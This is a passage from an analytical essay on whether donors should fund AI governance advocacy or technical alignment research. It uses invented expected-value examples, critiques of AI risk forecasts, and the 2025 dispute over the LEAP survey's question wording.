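The probabilities measure different things. Metaculus's 21% is the chance of one kind of American rule in one year, and its 1% is the chance that a research field reaches its goal before weak AGI. But Dickens's model includes a reason a headline probability might still help a donor.

He compares a donation to alignment research to a vote, which changes the result only if the other votes are tied. The donation matters only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs. His median guesses were that a solution costs $100 billion and that the world will spend $1 billion. If he were confident in both figures, the chance that a donation matters would be practically zero. Because he is uncertain, he gives both figures wide ranges that overlap, which leaves some chance that it does.

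In this model, the probability of success becomes more sensitive to money as it approaches 50%. Suppose a donor's uncertainty about the ratio of spending to cost follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The benefit of spending 10% more is proportional to the height of the curve where spending equals cost. A goal with a 12% chance of success gains half as much as one with a 50% chance, and one with a 1% chance gains about a fifteenth as much. Dickens found that his ranking reversed if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention was close to 50%. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, policy came out more than 1,000 times better.

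A donor who sees an estimate of 1% can therefore reasonably look elsewhere, but this shortcut works only if the uncertainty is equally wide for both goals and both are worth the same once achieved. Doubling the width halves the benefit, and a law is not worth the same as a solution to alignment.

### An invented comparison

Take a rule whose only effect is to give researchers more time, and suppose that companies always obey it. All the numbers are invented:

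- The risk of catastrophe is 35% if alignment is unsolved when powerful AI arrives, and 5% if researchers have solved it.
- The chance that they solve it in time is 50% without the rule and 70% with it.
- The rule has a 15% chance of becoming law.

Without the rule, the risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35%, or 20%. With the rule, it is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 35%, or 14%. The rule therefore lowers the risk by 6 percentage points if it passes.

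Suppose a donor's money could either raise the chance of the rule by two points, from 15% to 17%, or raise the chance of solving alignment by one point, whether or not the rule passes. Spending it on the rule removes 0.02 × 6, or 0.12 points of risk, while spending it on research removes 0.01 × 30, or 0.30 points. Research is the better use of the money, even though the rule's chance rises by twice as much.

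A five-point increase in the chance that the rule is adopted is worth the same as a one-point increase in the chance of solving alignment, because adopting the rule raises the chance of a solution by 20 points. The headline figures of 15% and 50% don't give this ratio.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The figures are the percentage points of risk that the donor's money removes.

| Change to the example | Money spent on the rule | Money spent on research | Better buy |
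|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.30 | research |
| The rule has a 60% chance of passing, not 15% | 0.12 | 0.30 | research |
| Both risks are a tenth as large, 3.5% and 0.5% | 0.012 | 0.030 | research |
| Companies obey the rule only half the time | 0.06 | 0.30 | research |
| The money buys six points of adoption, not two | 0.36 | 0.30 | rule |
| The rule also cuts the risk from unsolved alignment from 35% to 10% | 0.27 | 0.26 | rule, just |
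| The extra research finishes in time only if the rule passes | 0.12 | 0.045 | rule |

Quadrupling the rule's chance of passing doesn't change the ranking, and neither does cutting both risks to a tenth, since that reduces both benefits by the same proportion. The ranking reverses if advocacy changes votes at a lower cost than the donor assumed, if the rule protects people even when alignment fails (for instance, by keeping companies from deploying a system that nobody can control), or if the research needs time that only the rule provides. The last case is close to the view of MIRI, which doubts that its technical work will have time to produce results if policy fails.

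The example also depends on the money adding a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of passage. If advocacy multiplies that chance instead, the starting figure matters. Raising the chance by a tenth adds 1.5 points if it starts at 15%, but only 0.1 if it starts at 1%.

### Counting the same benefit twice

The example uses two chances of solving alignment, 50% without the rule and 70% with it, but forecasters asked whether researchers will solve alignment in time give a single figure. If they know all the inputs, they should answer 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 70%, or 53%. Three of those percentage points come from the chance that the rule passes.

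A donor who takes 53% as the chance without the rule will count the rule's benefit twice. She correctly calculates a risk of 19.1%, which already includes the rule, then subtracts another 0.9 points for the rule's 15% chance of removing 6 points. The error is small because the rule is unlikely to pass. If it had an 80% chance, the forecast would be 66% and the true risk 15.2%, but subtracting the rule's expected benefit of 4.8 points again would give 10.4%. The error is therefore largest for the measures that people most expect to pass.

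The mismatch can also make governance look unnecessary. A donor might see that forecasters think researchers will probably solve alignment, and conclude that nobody needs to work on governance. But if the forecasters were optimistic because they expected governance to succeed, neglecting it would remove the reason for their optimism.

Some people avoid the problem by stating what they assume about policy. The leaders of research at MIRI would put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. According to *Different senses of alignment by default*, the AI commentator Liron Shapira also conditions his estimate on no special policy response. But the same post describes an optimistic position on which technical research, plausible policy and unusually careful companies succeed together. A low risk estimate from someone who holds that position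 includes the effect of governance, so it isn't comparable with Shapira's or MIRI's.

A reader of an essay on AI risk by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought the problem was fatal. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would try to deflect it, so the overall probability of extinction is lower than the probability if nobody acts. The lower figure doesn't mean that nobody needs to act. Asteroids and climate change both have a fairly clear baseline without mitigation. The reader argued that AI doesn't, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

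That is a strong objection to a single risk figure, but a weaker one to comparing two grants. A donor needs estimates for the world with and without the rule, and companies can do their ordinary product work in either case. She doesn't need to know how dangerous AI would be if nobody tried to make it safe.

### Which way the errors run

Low odds for laws can make policy look hopeless. Someone who reads that a US–China treaty has a 12% chance before 2030 may not read further, even though the starting odds made no difference in the invented example.

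Near-zero odds for alignment have the same effect on research, even though Metaculus' 1% estimate covers only a full solution before weak AGI. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update argued that the failure so far to solve the core problem was weak evidence that nobody could solve it within ten years. The commenter guessed that perhaps 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them thought alike.

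A missing number is harder to handle, because people guess at it without noticing. Dickens had followed alignment research for about a decade and thought it wouldn't work. He admitted knowing little about policy, but concluded that it might work. He may be right, since the political climate had improved. But a field also looks more promising to someone who hasn't spent years following its failures.

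The most important gap is probably the chance that companies would use an alignment method once it existed. People tend to assume that everyone will adopt a solution, as the invented example does. Suppose instead that companies would use it 60% of the time without the rule and always with it. The risk is then 26% without the rule and 14% with it. Raising the chance that the rule is adopted by two percentage points therefore removes 0.24 points of risk, while raising the chance of solving alignment by one point removes 0.20. This reverses the ranking, and the only change is that the chance of companies using the method without the rule, previously an unstated 100%, is now 60%.

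The errors don't cancel predictably. Two people who read the same forecasts can lean towards opposite fields if one is pessimistic about Congress and the other about alignment.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would reject the exercise at an earlier point. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: from past cases, from a reliable theory or from personal judgement. Car insurers use past cases, and astronomers use theory to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones. For extinction caused by AI, they say, there are no past cases and no reliable theory, which leaves personal judgement.

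Judgements vary enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts' upper quartile, 12%, was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

A track record cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier score. So someone who overestimates rare disasters a thousandfold could still have an excellent record.

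Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the probabilities to justify public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which would include donors and job-seekers. But their objection still applies when a donor pays for advocacy, because she is asking a government to act, and legislators will need more than her estimate to justify acting.

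Their strongest evidence also concerns the level of risk, which cancels out in the invented comparison. A donor who puts the two risks at 35% and 5% should rank the grants in the same order as one who puts them at 3.5% and 0.5%. The figures that do affect the ranking are no better supported. No past case or theory shows that a rule would raise the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 70%.

Forecasts of legislation are easier to defend, because Congress has considered thousands of bills and a bill's fate is usually clear within two years, so forecasters can build a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this type, such as when AI will reach a given milestone, provided the question is unambiguous. But a donor who used only testable numbers would have estimates of whether laws will pass and none for the effects of those laws or for technical research, and would again face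 the problem of missing numbers.

Molly Hickman, who then worked at Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vague words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asked by how much. Aryeh Englander made a similar objection in the comments on their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil: if the estimates are too uncertain to support restrictions, they are too uncertain to show that restrictions backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That principle is reasonable for a legislature, but it doesn't help a donor choose between the two fields.

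One of Hickman's examples supports her case, perhaps unintentionally, because it contains a mistake that nobody could have caught if she had used words such as "very unlikely" instead of numbers. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. Those figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate.

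The principle that people can assign probabilities to unique events isn't really in dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends it by asking how the leader of a Mars mission could otherwise convey how unlikely success is, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree. A participant in the discussion of *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* takes a middle position, that people should give ranges and widen them as events become less like anything in the past.

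Ranges can show a donor which uncertainty matters to her choice. Suppose she thinks the rule would raise the chance of solving alignment by somewhere between 5 and 40 points. Two more points of adoption would then remove between 0.03 and 0.24 points of risk, which is less than the 0.30 from research, so she doesn't need a more precise estimate of the rule's effect. But if the rule's effect is 20 points and her money might buy anywhere from one to ten points of adoption, the range is 0.06 to 0.60. Either option could then remove more risk, and it would be more useful to find out how much adoption her money would buy than to refine her estimate of the rule's effect.

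### The 2025 dispute over a survey question

Even people who accept probabilities in principle can lose track of what a question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts about AI progress through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one survey, experts were asked what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, instead stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" progress scenario by 2030.

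Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should give the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning.

The blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would pick "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. Her chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. The survey's wording, however, asked for the share of the panel that would pick "rapid". If she expects that share to be 90% with rapid progress and 20% without it, her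 best answer is 36% under a scoring rule that penalises squared errors and 20% under one that penalises absolute errors. The same belief can therefore produce 23%, 36% or 20%, and few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question.

The institute corrected the wording in its report, but its researchers defended the design. They argued that in 2030 they can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. They also said the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

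Bouchard originally complained that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher, which could have pulled every answer towards faster progress. A co-author of the report replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

Changes in answer format can matter far more than this. Bouchard notes that in a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, which is larger than the gap between the lowest and highest estimates of what a basis point costs. A donor therefore can't learn anything about either field by comparing a governance figure from one format with a technical figure from the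 other.

### What a fair survey would ask, and whom

A fair survey would use one outcome and one date throughout, such as an AI takeover by 2040, and would name a specific rule and define a solution to alignment by tests that outsiders could run. Each respondent would then estimate:

1. the chance that the rule passes
2. the chance that researchers solve alignment in time if the rule passes by one vote, and if it fails by one vote
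3. the chance that companies use the solution, with the rule and without it
4. the risk in each combination of rule or no rule, and solution in use or not
5. how far $10 million over two years would move the chance of the rule passing if spent on advocacy
6. how far the same sum would move the chance of a solution if spent on research, with the rule and without it

A separate question would cover spending on enforcement, which the invented comparison leaves out. Respondents should be able to give a negative answer for each grant, since many people think some advocacy and some research do harm.

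The two grants would have to be comparable. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* objected that the policy people it described weren't equivalent to technical researchers, who usually have about five years of research or work experience. The commenter also guessed that technical researchers who fit the same description could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000. Real grant proposals with the names removed would be easier to judge than a description such as "exceptional researcher".

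Half the respondents could answer in percent and half as "1 in X", to measure how much the format matters. The survey should also vary which field comes first. titotal suggests asking people directly what they believe, then adding questions that researchers can score later, which would work here too. Respondents could forecast whether the bill will get a committee vote within a year, and whether a particular alignment method will still work on a larger model. Poor scores on those questions would be a reason to discount a respondent's other answers, though good scores wouldn't prove that the respondent is right about takeover.

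The choice of respondents matters as much as the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI researchers, safety researchers and forecasters all tend to expect AI to be momentous already, so averaging their answers wouldn't remove the bias. The survey would need sceptics too. It would also need congressional staff, regulators and engineers inside AI companies, who know more than forecasters do about whether companies obey rules and adopt new methods. Everyone should answer the questions on both fields and disclose which one pays them. The head of CeSIA made this disclosure at the top of the 2026 post and told readers to discount its claims accordingly.

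The Forecasting Research Institute could do much of this with its existing panel, which includes 119 people working on AI policy, 76 in the AI industry, 76 computer scientists and 60 superforecasters. The panelists wouldn't have to agree on the overall risk first, because it cancels out when we divide each person's estimate for one grant by their estimate for the other.

The researchers should do that division for each respondent before averaging. They should also publish the spread of the results, since an average can hide disagreement here, as it can in ratings of policy goals.
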